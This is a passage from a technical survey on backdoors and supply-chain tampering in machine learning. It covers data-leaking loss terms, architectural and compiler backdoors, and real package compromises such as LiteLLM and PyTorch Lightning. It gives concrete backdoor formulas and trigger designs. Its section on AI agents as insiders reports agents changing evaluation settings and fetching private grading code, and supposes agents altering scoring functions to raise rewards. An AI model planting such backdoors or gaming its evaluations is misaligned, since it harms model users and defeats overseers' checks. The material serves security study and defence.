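| The sign of each weight | The weights | 64 pictures, with some errors |
| Answers to meaningless inputs | Ordinary queries | 2,091 queries for each picture |

Overwriting the lowest bits of the weights is the easiest method because the code can wait until training is over. A standard 32-bit weight has 23 bits after its leading digit, and changing the last eight alters the weight by less than 0.004%, so the model's accuracy hardly changes. However, rounding the weights destroys the data stored in those bits.

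The next two methods add a term to the loss. If θ is the list of n weights and s is the secret data, the terms are

−λ |corr(θ, s)|, which makes the weights rise and fall with the pixel values

(λ/n) Σᵢ max(0, −θᵢsᵢ), which penalises each weight whose sign doesn't match a secret bit, with sᵢ = +1 or −1

λ controls how strongly the term affects training. Programmers routinely add penalty terms to a loss to keep the weights small, so an extra one does not look out of place. When every sign is wrong, the second term even equals one of the standard penalties.

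The last method works when the attacker can only send queries. The code adds meaningless images to the training set, for example black ones with a single lit pixel, and encodes the secret in their labels. With ten classes, each label can carry three bits. The network has to memorise these labels because there is no pattern to learn, and large networks are good at memorising. The attacker later generates the same images and reads the labels back. Song and colleagues used this method to recover 17 complete faces from a model that answered only "male" or "female", which gave them one bit per answer.

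### Revealing who was in the data

Recovering a whole picture takes so many queries that this approach can expose only a few dozen pictures before accuracy drops. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* describes an attack that only determines whether a given record was in the training data. If the model was trained on cancer patients, membership reveals a diagnosis. The attack needs just one bit per record, so it can cover the entire dataset.

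For each training image x, the altered loss function computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if x changes at all. It uses the hash to seed a random image x* and trains the model on both x and x*. To test later whether x was in the training data, the attacker computes x* and sends it to the model. If the model is extremely confident about x*, which is just noise, it must have been trained on x* and therefore on x.

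On its own, this technique found 52% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of non-members. The noise images skewed the batch averages that the model's normalisation layers use. The attacker's code therefore gives the model a second set of these layers, which handles only inputs with the mean and spread of the noise images. With this change, the attack found 99.8% of members across all the models and datasets tested.

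Accuracy on the main task fell by an average of 0.77 percentage points across the five main datasets. A standard privacy test, which queries the model with the real images, detected 12.9% of members in the altered models and 13.0% in clean ones, so someone who ran it would conclude that the code was safe.

Training took 165 minutes instead of 85. When the code replaced 30% of the training images with noise images rather than adding extra ones, the time fell to 108 minutes and the attack still found 99.8% of members on CIFAR-10.

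The attacker needs an exact copy of the record, because changing one pixel gives a different hash. The attack can therefore confirm that a known file was in the training set, but it can't discover unknown patients. It also did worse on a network without normalisation layers, where it found 48% of members. Differentially private training reduced its success to 4.7%, but also lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. That protection is library code too, so an attacker with wider access could alter it.

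### Blind and observing attackers compared

Both kinds of code can react to the state of training. The two backdoors differ more in how much of the program they can reach and in what the attacker must decide beforehand.

| | Blind backdoor in the loss | (A)iSpy backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker fixes before release | Task, trigger and target answer | A secret noise pattern |
| What the code uses | Model, current batch and labels | Current batch, labels and the gradients that training applies |
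| Doctored training data | None | At least one image |
| Help during training | None | A partner who supplies the image |
| Success on ImageNet | 99% | 92–93% from one image |
| Main added cost | One forward and two backward passes per attacked batch | Checking each batch and repeating the image |

The blind attack looks better for an attacker who already knows what the model should do wrong. It worked more often in these tests, although the two teams used different triggers and training set-ups, and it involves fewer people. It also fits into a loss function, which projects often rewrite.

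Observing the training run helps an attacker most when the attack needs something that exists only during the run. The loss function in the blind attack, for example, has no access to the learning rate, so it could not leak that value. The attacker also could not change the trigger after release. However, (A)iSpy's backdoor needs a partner who can get an image into the training data, so a closed data supply stops it but does not stop the blind backdoor.

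## Attacks through model definitions, compilers and runtimes

Backdoors planted through the loss or the gradients end up in the weights, so a new model trained with clean code won't have them. An attacker can instead hide a backdoor in the model definition, which is the code that lists a network's layers and connects them, or in the compiler that turns the trained network into machine code. These backdoors don't require tampering with the training data or the weights.

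### A backdoor in the network's structure

Most users load the definition of a well-known network from a package such as torchvision or copy it from a public repository, where versions often differ in small ways. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that such a definition can itself contain a backdoor, called an architectural backdoor.

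They added a connection that takes the input image past most of the network to a late pooling layer, which averages neighbouring values. For pixel values x between −1 (black) and 1 (white), the altered layer computes

A = avgpool[(e^(βx) − δ)^α] · avgpool[(e^(−βx) − δ)^α]

The first average is large when a patch of 3×3 pixels contains white, and the second when it contains black. With β = δ = 1 and α = 10, the settings from a simpler version of the attack, A is about 12,400 for a black and white checkerboard, 2.3 for an all-white patch and 0 for a mid-grey one. The layer adds A to its normal output, and a large A outweighs everything the network has computed about the picture. An average doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged, so a sharp edge between pure black and pure white should also trigger the backdoor.

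The formula contains no weights, so training can't change it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tested this by training three versions of VGG-11, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, each with a different backdoor. One backdoor was in the architecture, one came from doctored training data and one from hand-edited weights. They then replaced all the weights with new random ones and trained the networks to recognise 12 celebrities, repeating this 50 times. The two backdoors stored in weights disappeared. With the architectural one, a small checkerboard in the corner of the photograph still reduced accuracy to random guessing, and in one set of examples it made the network label every face as Will Smith.

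In this early version, the attacker could make the network fail but couldn't choose which wrong answer it gave. If ordinary pictures set off the detector slightly during training, the rest of the network could also learn to cancel out the detector's effect. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 81.4% to 80.2%.

### Triggers built from logic gates

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, overcame these limits by building the detector from logic gates. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then

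NAND(a, b) = sign((1 − a) + (1 − b))

is 0 when both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Any yes-or-no test is a combination of NAND gates, so the attacker can build a detector v that equals 1 for one chosen pattern and 0 for everything else. The gates have no weights either. They also don't have a recognisable form, since a random search found 1,067 exact ways to make a NAND gate from four ordinary operations.

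In one of their examples, the detector overrides the network's scores z in favour of a target class t:

z′ₖ = zₖ − maxⱼ zⱼ, for every class k

z″ₜ = z′ₜ + v(1 − minⱼ z′ⱼ)

After the first line, the highest score is 0. If v = 1, the second line raises the target's score to at least 1, so the target has the highest score whatever the weights are. If v = 0, the two lines only shift all the scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities. With these lines in its definition, the clothing classifier could label every picture containing the trigger as a bag, no matter how often its owner retrained it.

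Langford and colleagues built twelve types of architectural backdoor, which differ in how they detect the trigger, how the signal travels through the network and whether the attacker chooses the model's output. On CIFAR-10, all twelve worked every time without reducing accuracy. Half needed nine or fewer extra lines of code, and all but one slowed inference by 3.5% to 8%. Developers in a small study recognised such backdoors as suspicious only 37% of the time.

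Networks trained with the same seed had bit-for-bit identical weights with and without the backdoor, because the detector stayed at 0 throughout training. Inspecting the weights therefore cannot reveal the backdoor. Loading the weights into an unmodified definition removes it, and loading clean weights into a tampered definition adds it. PyTorch users usually save only the weights, so a model could be clean on the machine that trained it and have a backdoor on the machine that runs it.

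### Steering a large model

Few companies train large models from scratch, so a backdoor in such a model doesn't need to survive that. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, attacked models that handle both images and text. If φ(x) is the list of numbers that one layer produces for an input x, their altered definition replaces it with

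φ̃(x) = φ(x) + T(x)s, where s = λ(μ_A − μ_B)

T(x) is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The trigger can be a character that looks like an ordinary letter but has a different character code. μ_A is the layer's average output for prompts with the content the attacker wants, such as violence, and μ_B is its average output for harmless prompts. Adding s pushes the model towards the attacker's content, and λ sets how strongly. Because the formula adds to φ(x) rather than replacing it, an image generator can keep the requested scene and insert something violent into it.

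The attacker has to calculate s before releasing the model and store it with the weights. In a network trained from new random weights, s would no longer represent violence, so this backdoor is less durable than one made of logic gates. But it can change what a model writes or draws in ways that simply overriding class scores can't.

There is no confirmed case of an attacker using an architectural backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports that a scanner from the security company Protect AI flagged suspicious structures in public models on Hugging Face, including one called SoccerTwos, but that nobody had publicly shown that any trigger could activate the structures.

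### Stealing from other users in the same batch

A company that serves a model to many people usually processes several requests together in a batch to use the hardware more efficiently. The calculations for different users should stay separate. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes language models altered so that an attacker who sends an ordinary request containing a trigger can access other users' data in the same batch.

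In a "get" attack, the model copies the victim's answer into the attacker's answer. In a "set" attack, it sends the attacker's answer to the victim. Both attacks copy memory from one place in the batch to another, so they always work once triggered, but neither reveals what the victim asked.

A "steer" attack can reveal the user's prompt by changing the calculation in one or two layers so that the model repeats the prompt before answering it. Küchler and colleagues found this change by fine-tuning those layers on 100 short texts. With the best layer and wording, the prompt appeared in the answer 93% of the time for Gemma-2B, 99% for Apertus-8B and 100% for Qwen2-VL-2B, compared with 5–8% for the unaltered models. A poor choice of layer reduced Gemma's rate to 7%, but an attacker can try every layer before releasing the model.

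The attacker can't choose whose request ends up in the same batch, so the attack is better suited to eavesdropping on strangers than to spying on a particular person. It fails if the company never batches different customers' requests together.

Küchler and colleagues also wrote a program that can prove a model doesn't leak in this way. It gives each user's input a number and tracks these numbers through the model's graph of operations. For every intermediate value, it keeps only the lowest and highest numbers of the inputs that could have influenced it. If the two are equal, the value depends on one user's input, and if they differ, it mixes inputs from several users.

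The program checked 1,680 files in ONNX, a common format for storing a model as a graph. It proved 361 safe and found leaks in 269. The leaks were accidental and came from dynamic quantisation, which rounds numbers to save time. The rounding depended on the largest and smallest values in the whole batch, so one user's input could slightly change another's result. The program gave no proof for the rest, partly because it needs fixed input sizes and a rule for every operation. Each proof covers only the input size tested and assumes that the compiler translates the graph faithfully.

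### ImpNet: a backdoor from the compiler

ImpNet, the attack by Clifford and colleagues, breaks exactly that assumption. They modified TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks, so that it adds a detector to every model it compiles. If f(x) is the model's answer, y* is the attacker's and t is 1 when the trigger is present, the compiled program returns

(1 − t) f(x) + t y*

Clifford and colleagues describe three ways this could reach a victim:

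1. The victim downloads a model that the attacker has already compiled.
2. The victim installs a ready-made compiler, or uses an online compilation service, without checking the code.
3. The attacker contributes support for a new chip, or a new optimisation, to a compiler project and hides the backdoor in it.

The image trigger is a pattern of repeated values in a patch of 10×10 pixels. A secret mask assigns a 0 or a 1 to each pixel in each of the three colour channels. The detector looks for a patch in which, for each channel, all pixels marked 1 share one value and all pixels marked 0 share a different one. The attacker picks a smooth part of the photograph, fills it with its average colour and shifts the pixels marked 0 by a single brightness step, a change too small to see.

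The mask has 10 × 10 × 3 = 300 entries, or 300 bits of entropy if the attacker chooses them at random, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible masks, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A defender who knows the method but can only query the model with images and see its outputs would have to guess the right mask. One image can test many masks at once because the detector accepts the patch in any position and any colour. A 224 × 224 image has 46,225 positions for the patch, and each can match at most about a million masks, so the defender would need more than 10⁷⁹ images to test every mask. A nearly correct guess doesn't help, because the output stays the same until all 300 entries match.

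The text version is much weaker. Its trigger is the spacing between seven uses of the word "and", with each gap one to nine tokens long. This allows 9⁷ = 4,782,969 patterns, or about 22 bits. The example pattern doesn't occur in Wikipedia, so ordinary testing wouldn't find it. But a defender who knew the method and tried 1,000 texts per second could test every pattern in about 80 minutes.

ImpNet worked in 100% of tests and didn't reduce accuracy, as expected of a fixed rule. Retraining doesn't help if the victim compiles the new model with the same compiler. But the image trigger is fragile, because JPEG compression or added noise changes the exact pixel values it needs. Clifford and colleagues suggest that sturdier triggers could survive this, but they didn't build one.

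### An honest compiler and a malicious model

An attacker can also exploit a compiler without changing it. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the result. In the usual 32-bit format, (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 equals 1, but 10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) equals 0, because −10⁸ + 1 rounds back to −10⁸. Compilers reorder and merge operations to save time, which makes a compiled model's outputs slightly different from the original's. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions before and after compilation on 100 test images per model and found that these differences never changed the predicted class.

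They then designed models in which the differences do matter. The attacker here is the person who supplies the model, and they prepare it as follows:

1. They split the network at its first activation layer, such as a ReLU. M₁ is the first part in the original model and C₁ is the same part after compilation.
2. They search for a trigger that makes some outputs of the first part unusually large.
3. They look for a threshold V that falls between the two versions, so that for most pictures with the trigger, M₁ < V < C₁.
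4. They subtract V just before the ReLU. In the original model the result is negative and becomes zero, while in the compiled model a small positive number gets through.
5. They fine-tune the rest of the network to give the attacker's answer when it receives that small number and the correct answer otherwise.

Chen and colleagues tested six image models with three compilers (PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime) on both CPUs and GPUs. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's answer about as often as guessing would. After compilation, it did so between 96.6% and 100% of the time. On clean images, the original and compiled versions agreed at least 99.9% of the time. Accuracy on clean images was up to three percentage points lower than a normal model's, but a victim who had only the attacker's model would hardly notice.

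Four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual in the original models. Chen and colleagues didn't run them on the compiled models, although at least one of the detectors needs only a model's outputs and might have caught the backdoor there. Fine-tuning on clean data was a fairly good defence. It reduced the backdoor's success rate to between 5% and 24% on the three models tested, which was still above chance.

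The attack works better if the attacker knows which compiler the victim will use. Some backdoors also worked with other compilers, and the attacker could deliberately limit a backdoor to one. The backdoor in a model built for PyTorch's compiler on a GPU had a success rate of 99.8% in that set-up and about 11%, close to chance, in the other five.

Chen and colleagues also searched 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, all unaltered, for "natural triggers" and found them in 31. They looked for images whose two most likely classes were almost tied, so that the compiler's rounding could change the prediction. They then replaced as many pixels as possible with random values while compilation still changed the prediction at least 80% of the time, and took the remaining pixels as the trigger.

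The term "backdoor" fits poorly here because the triggers are large, nobody planted them, and they only switch the model between two answers to which it already assigned equal probability. Still, the finding shows that a model tested before compilation may make different decisions afterwards.

### Which of these attacks tamper with the library

Under the earlier definition, these attacks are library tampering only when they change library code that the victim runs.

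| Attack | What the attacker changes | Does training again from scratch remove it? | Library tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic gates in a library's model definition | The definition | No | Yes |
| Logic gates in a definition from a stranger's repository | The definition | No, if the victim reuses it | No |
| Batch attack in a downloaded ONNX file | The model's graph | Yes, if the victim builds a new graph with honest code | No |
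| ImpNet in the victim's compiler | The compiler | No | Yes |
| ImpNet in a downloaded, compiled model | A compiler on the attacker's machine | Yes, if the victim's own compiler is honest | No |
| Attack by Chen and colleagues | The weights | Yes | No |

The same backdoor can fall inside or outside this threat model, depending on how it is inserted. Küchler and colleagues edited ONNX files directly, but they point out that a malicious package of the kind Gao and colleagues describe, or a malicious compiler, could make the same changes to a clean model. No form of the attack by Chen and colleagues fits the threat model, because the compiler works as its developers intended, and reinstalling it from a trusted source would not stop the attack.

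### Thompson's compiler

Clifford and colleagues begin their paper with a much older attack. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how to hide a backdoor in a program whose source code is clean. The attack relies on the fact that the compiler for the C language was itself written in C:

1. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised Unix's login program and made it accept an extra password.
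2. He added more code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions into it.
3. He compiled this version, installed it as the official compiler and deleted the additions from the source.

Anyone who then used the installed compiler to build a new one from clean source got both additions again. Thompson also gave a harmless example of how a compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source. The character code for a vertical tab is 11. Once a programmer has compiled a version whose source includes the number 11, the next version's source can use only the character's symbol, and the number remains only in the compiled program.

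Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". He added that the same trick would work in an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode, and would be harder to detect at each lower level. His argument applies well to neural networks, which depend on graph compilers, kernels, drivers and chips. An auditor could approve a model's data, architecture and weights and still miss ImpNet.

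Thompson's attack was so persistent because it copied itself into each new version of the compiler. ImpNet can't do this, because TVM compiles neural networks and doesn't compile itself. Its code has to stay in TVM's source or in the installed program. Rebuilding TVM from clean source removes it, unless the ordinary compiler used for the rebuild is infected in Thompson's way. Diverse double-compiling can detect that kind of infection. Architectural backdoors resemble Thompson's attack even less, since they are written in source code that anyone can read.

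In other respects the attacker's job is easier now. Thompson's code had to recognise two particular programs, and a thorough rewrite of either could have broken it. ImpNet only needs to find a model's input and output, which are marked in the graph of any model. A correctly compiled login program also accepts exactly the passwords its source code specifies, so any difference is a fault. But compiled neural networks normally differ slightly from the originals, so anyone comparing the two has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Chen and colleagues built models that exploit differences small enough to pass as ordinary rounding.

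## What attackers of machine learning packages have done

In December 2022, an attacker replaced part of PyTorch's compiler on users' computers, but used it to copy files, not to change models. The replaced package, torchtriton, provided the Triton language that TorchInductor uses for GPU code. PyTorch distributed it through its own index, along with the nightly builds (daily test versions). The attacker registered the same name on PyPI, and pip gave PyPI precedence. In a notice on 31 December, PyTorch (2022) explained that anyone who had used pip to install a Linux nightly between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's package.

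The attacker had added a program to the package, and it ran when someone imported Triton. PyTorch does not import Triton by default, so some people who installed the package may never have run the program. It collected environment variables (settings that often include passwords), the user's login keys and up to 1,000 files from the home directory, and sent them out through encrypted DNS queries, which normally look up internet addresses. The PyTorch team learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December, five days after the first affected installs. The attacker didn't need access to PyTorch's repository or servers, and the team could have prevented the attack by registering the package's name on PyPI first.

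Security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could have gone much further. PyTorch ran some of its automated GitHub jobs on its own machines, and apparently required approval only for first-time contributors. The researchers became contributors by submitting a typo fix, after which their pull requests could run code on those machines without approval (Willison, 2024). Such machines keep their state between jobs by default, so an intruder can stay on them, according to SecurityWeek.

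The write-up carried by PyCoder's Weekly lists credentials that the project's jobs used, including a key for uploading PyTorch files to Amazon's cloud and tokens (strings that work like passwords for programs) for Conda and two automated GitHub accounts. Techzine's *Critical supply chain attack possible via PyTorch* reports that an attacker could have uploaded malicious PyTorch releases. The attack was a demonstration, so users received no altered code, but it is the clearest evidence that outsiders could have tampered with PyTorch's own releases. Requiring approval for every outside contributor would have blocked this route.

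### Attacks on packages that train models

The ultralytics package is a deep learning library built on PyTorch. It defines, trains and runs YOLO, a family of networks that find objects in pictures. An attacker published four malicious versions of the package between 4 and 7 December 2024.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes two routes. For the first two versions, the attacker tampered with the build cache, which stores files between builds. The project's automated release workflow then built the malicious packages and published them with genuine records of their origin. For the other two versions, the attacker used an old PyPI token that the project had never revoked. Khan had reported a weakness in the project's workflows to Ultralytics that August, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*.

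TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack* reports that the added code installed XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency on the victim's computer. Mining uses a lot of processing power, which made it easy to notice. Users saw unusual processor activity, and the abuse detection system of Google Colab, a service for running Python programs online, raised alarms within hours of the first malicious release. Snyk calculates that the last two versions still stayed on PyPI for about eight hours each. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) puts the total time at more than 12 hours.

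PyTorch Lightning is even closer to the code that researchers have used in their attacks. It runs its users' training loops, so batches, losses and gradients all pass through it. On 30 April 2026, its developer, Lightning AI, announced that versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 contained code that appeared to collect credentials. In its advisory, published in OSV as *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), the company told users to replace every password and key that the code might have reached. It did not say when the code was discovered, and it was still investigating the cause when it updated the advisory on 12 May.

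*Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (Paganini, 2026) describes malicious code that ran as soon as a program imported the PyTorch Lightning package. The code downloaded a JavaScript runtime and used it to run an 11.4-megabyte script. The script searched for cloud keys, GitHub tokens and browser passwords, and let the attackers run commands on the computer. Microsoft saw the malware on only a small number of devices.

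Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* found that the attacker had changed only four files. The evidence suggested that the attacker had used valid publishing credentials outside the normal release process, but it didn't show how they had got them. None of these accounts describes a change to the training loop.

### Attacks on the software around models

LiteLLM passes a program's requests to models from many companies, and Microsoft's Agent Framework helps developers build AI agents. Neither is a deep learning library, and neither normally handles gradients or weights. But both handle valuable credentials. A LiteLLM server, for example, often stores a company's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers.

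The first attack on LiteLLM took place on 24 March 2026, although some papers date it to 2024. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), a malicious version of the security scanner Trivy exposed a publishing token, which the attackers used to upload malware. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) identifies the malicious LiteLLM versions as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 and links them to a campaign that had started with Trivy five days earlier.

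A bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the computer crashed, which is how people discovered it, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026). Callum McMahon, who reported the attack to PyPI, used Anthropic's model Claude to help confirm that the package was malicious (Willison, 2026).

PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. Between the upload and the block, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or nearly 800 times a minute. That was almost half the package's usual download rate, because many installations fetched whichever version was newest. Willison (2026) relayed an earlier count of 46,996, which covered only 46 minutes. In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials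 Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malware may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

The second attack on LiteLLM, in October, was more elaborate. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives the project's own account:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal platform. The team noticed and removed it from the public repository, but never revoked it.
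2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and stole a token that gave owner-level access to all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories.
3. The attacker ran jobs that collected more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to make the release system build from a malicious repository. They could not get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions.
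5. On 21 October, they started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

LiteLLM normally required releases to be approved from an account tied to a physical device in its office. The team had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to publish fixes faster, but the owner's token would have let the attacker remove it anyway. Revoking the key in May would have stopped this attack.

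Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that LiteLLM's official system built and signed the malicious version 1.107.0. Checking the signature would therefore not have helped a user. The LiteLLM project noticed the release after about 80 minutes. By then it was also in the Docker images, which package the whole server. Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* that it could also fetch more code.

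Four weeks later, on 17 November, someone uploaded two malicious versions of agent-framework to PyPI. Microsoft confirmed that both contained code to steal credentials and that this code was not in the project's repository (Taylor, 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*). This code also ran every time Python started. It looked for cloud credentials and tokens for Hugging Face and package registries, among other things (Read, 2026, *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*).

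The attacker's code sent everything it collected to a free public website for inspecting web traffic, which captured at most 50 of the transmissions. The package has almost 200,000 downloads a month, so a more careful attacker could probably have stolen much more.

*Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026), by the security company SafeDep, reports that the company's scanner flagged the first compromised version after 22 minutes and the second after four. PyPI listed a second maintainer whose account was created on the day of the attack. SafeDep suspects that this account uploaded the files, but neither PyPI nor Microsoft had confirmed this when the report was published. Neither the compromised versions nor the last clean one had a signed record of origin, so users could not cryptographically tell Microsoft's uploads from the attacker's.

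| Package | Deep learning library? | How the malicious code got in | Time until someone noticed | What the code did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | Yes, part of PyTorch's compiler | The same name on another index | About five days | Copied files and keys |
| ultralytics | Yes | Altered build cache, then an old token | Hours | Mined cryptocurrency |
| PyTorch Lightning | Yes | Probably valid publishing credentials | Not given | Stole credentials, ran commands |
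| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No | Token exposed through Trivy | 79 minutes | Stole credentials |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | No | Stolen GitHub tokens | About 80 minutes | Stole credentials, fetched more code |
| agent-framework | No | Possibly a new maintainer account | 22 and 4 minutes | Stole credentials |

These attackers used a second package index, the build system or someone's credentials, so none of them needed to get a malicious change past a project's code reviewers. The table includes LiteLLM and agent-framework, which don't train models, because their code ran with the user's permissions. Malware that runs whenever Python starts also runs when a PyTorch training job starts in the same environment, and could replace functions there as Gao and colleagues describe.

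### The ByteDance intern

The best-known case of sabotaged model training involves an insider. In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large language models.

In a staff notice that Chinese media reported that November, ByteDance said the intern had been unhappy with how the team shared out its resources, and had written and altered code to attack the team's training jobs in June and July. The company also sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million dollars) and a public apology. A court in Beijing agreed to hear the case, which doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

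According to far more detailed anonymous posts, the intern had changed the PyTorch source code on the team's shared computers, including the code for random seeds and the optimiser, and had hidden code in saved model files so that it ran when colleagues loaded them. The posts also claimed that the intern attended the meetings where colleagues tried to find the fault, and adapted the attack to what they said. Some put the damage at more than 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars, which ByteDance called a serious exaggeration.

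If the posts are right about PyTorch, this was library tampering by an observing attacker who, unusually, could hear how the victims were investigating. ByteDance confirmed that the intern had altered code, but not that the code was PyTorch's. The posts' technical details are plausible, since loading a PyTorch model file could easily run hidden code in 2024, but a knowledgeable person would also include plausible details in a false or embellished account. There is good evidence that someone inside the company sabotaged training, but only weak evidence that they did it through a deep learning library.

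### AI agents as insiders

In security, an insider is someone with legitimate access who misuses it. Companies now give AI agents permission to edit research code, install packages and start training runs. An agent with these permissions can do most of what the intern allegedly did. It may also have written the training script and so know the architecture, the seed and the training settings, which would give it an advantage over the blind attacker of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov.

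An episode at OpenAI suggests that this is a practical concern. The company says, in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), that on 19 July 2026 five of its agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its own research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Neither action is library tampering, because neither changes what a library's functions compute. But an agent that can change how an evaluation runs may also be able to change the function that calculates the score.

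Agents may also have a reason to do this without an outside attacker. Training usually rewards them for high scores, and altering a shared scoring function is one way to get them. The change would fit the earlier definition of library tampering if the function still gave correct results in its usual tests. A sabotaged gradient or a backdoor is harder to explain this way, since it normally brings the agent no reward. Someone would have to instruct the agent to do it, or the agent would need a goal that its developers did not intend.

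In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker entered an experimental platform for AI agents that propose changes to code. To let the agents do this, LiteLLM had given the platform an unrestricted token from its GitHub owner's account. A human attacker took over this access, and Wang does not report that any agent misbehaved.

It makes sense to count AI agents with write access as insiders when deciding who could tamper with a library, though they may not have an employee's motives. An agent could make the same change by accident, by following a malicious instruction in a file it reads, or by trying to raise its score.

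### Whether model tampering is hypothetical

No one has publicly confirmed an attack in which a tampered deep learning library put a backdoor into a victim's model. A sceptic can reasonably take this as a sign that the threat exists mainly in research papers, because the attackers in three real incidents had the access that the papers assume but went after things they could use immediately. The torchtriton attacker had code in a compiler package, and ImpNet's attack also works in the compiler. The Lightning attacker had code in a package that handles gradients. The person who broke into LiteLLM had owner-level access to its repositories for eleven days.

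Attackers had good reason to steal credentials rather than backdoor models. A stolen cloud key is useful whatever the victim's model does, and the thief can use or sell it the same day. A backdoored model is useful only if the victim deploys it, the attacker can show it the trigger, and the wrong answer benefits the attacker. Malicious packages also tend to disappear within hours, so an attacker can corrupt few training runs. Song and colleagues published their attacks in 2017 and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov published theirs in 2020, so criminals have had years to copy them. If criminals had found them profitable, some clumsy attempt would probably have been discovered by now, as many clumsy thefts have been.

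We know only about the attacks that someone noticed. People noticed the March attack on LiteLLM because computers crashed, and the attack on Ultralytics because processors were unusually busy. SafeDep's scanner flagged agent-framework because it found a start-up file, code that collected credentials and an address to send them to. A backdoor in the loss function needs none of these. It adds some computing time, but the model still does its job and the victim has no stolen account to investigate.

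A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that attackers have tampered with models n times, and that each attack independently has a probability d of becoming public. The probability that none of them has become public is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If d, the chance that an attack is discovered, is 50%, ten attacks would all stay hidden only about 0.1% of the time, compared with 60% of the time if d is 5%. Nobody knows d, and the lack of known cases is strong evidence against frequent tampering only if such attacks are fairly easy to discover.

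Patient attackers exist elsewhere in open-source software. A trusted contributor to xz-utils, a widely used compression tool, helped maintain it for about two years before hiding malicious code in it. PyPI notes that part of the code was in a binary archive, where reviewers could not easily read it. A developer discovered the code in 2024, only because logging in to a computer had become slightly slower.

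Attackers can also use stolen credentials to tamper with packages and models. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers steal publishing tokens from developers and use them to put malware into more packages. Similarly, a thief with a stolen Hugging Face token that permits uploads could replace a company's published model. The malware in Lightning and in the October version of LiteLLM could run further commands or code, so examining its initial contents is not enough to determine everything the attackers may have done on a particular computer.

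Ordinary criminals probably have little reason to sabotage model training, because they can earn more with less effort by stealing credentials. This reasoning is much weaker for someone who wants to harm a particular project, such as a resentful colleague, a competitor or a government. The ByteDance case shows that at least one such person has sabotaged training, whether or not they tampered with PyTorch. Covert backdoors planted through a deep learning library, however, can still fairly be called hypothetical.

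## Whether tampering would be noticed

The chance d that an act of tampering becomes public depends on what people check before a release, during training and afterwards.

### What the usual tests cover

The three PyTorch projects that tested only the shape of the loss had thousands of forks (copies that other teams develop separately). Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov concluded that manual code review was the only defence against malicious code in such projects. Their finding is several years old, so the projects may test more now. But the tests are public, so an attacker can run them in advance and adjust the code until it passes.

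Tests of random numbers have a similar gap. Prabhu and colleagues found that most of the 13 libraries they examined check whether a seed gives the same numbers each time, or whether it gives the numbers the algorithm should produce. By their count, hardly any check whether the numbers follow the intended distribution. JAX Privacy does so for normally distributed noise, TensorFlow does so for two distributions when used through Keras, and PyTorch does so only in a module that, according to Prabhu and colleagues, no machine learning function uses.

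An exact comparison with expected numbers is stricter than a statistical test, so a crudely altered generator should fail the existing tests. The attack by Grosse and colleagues would pass them, because it leaves the generator alone and rearranges the weights afterwards.

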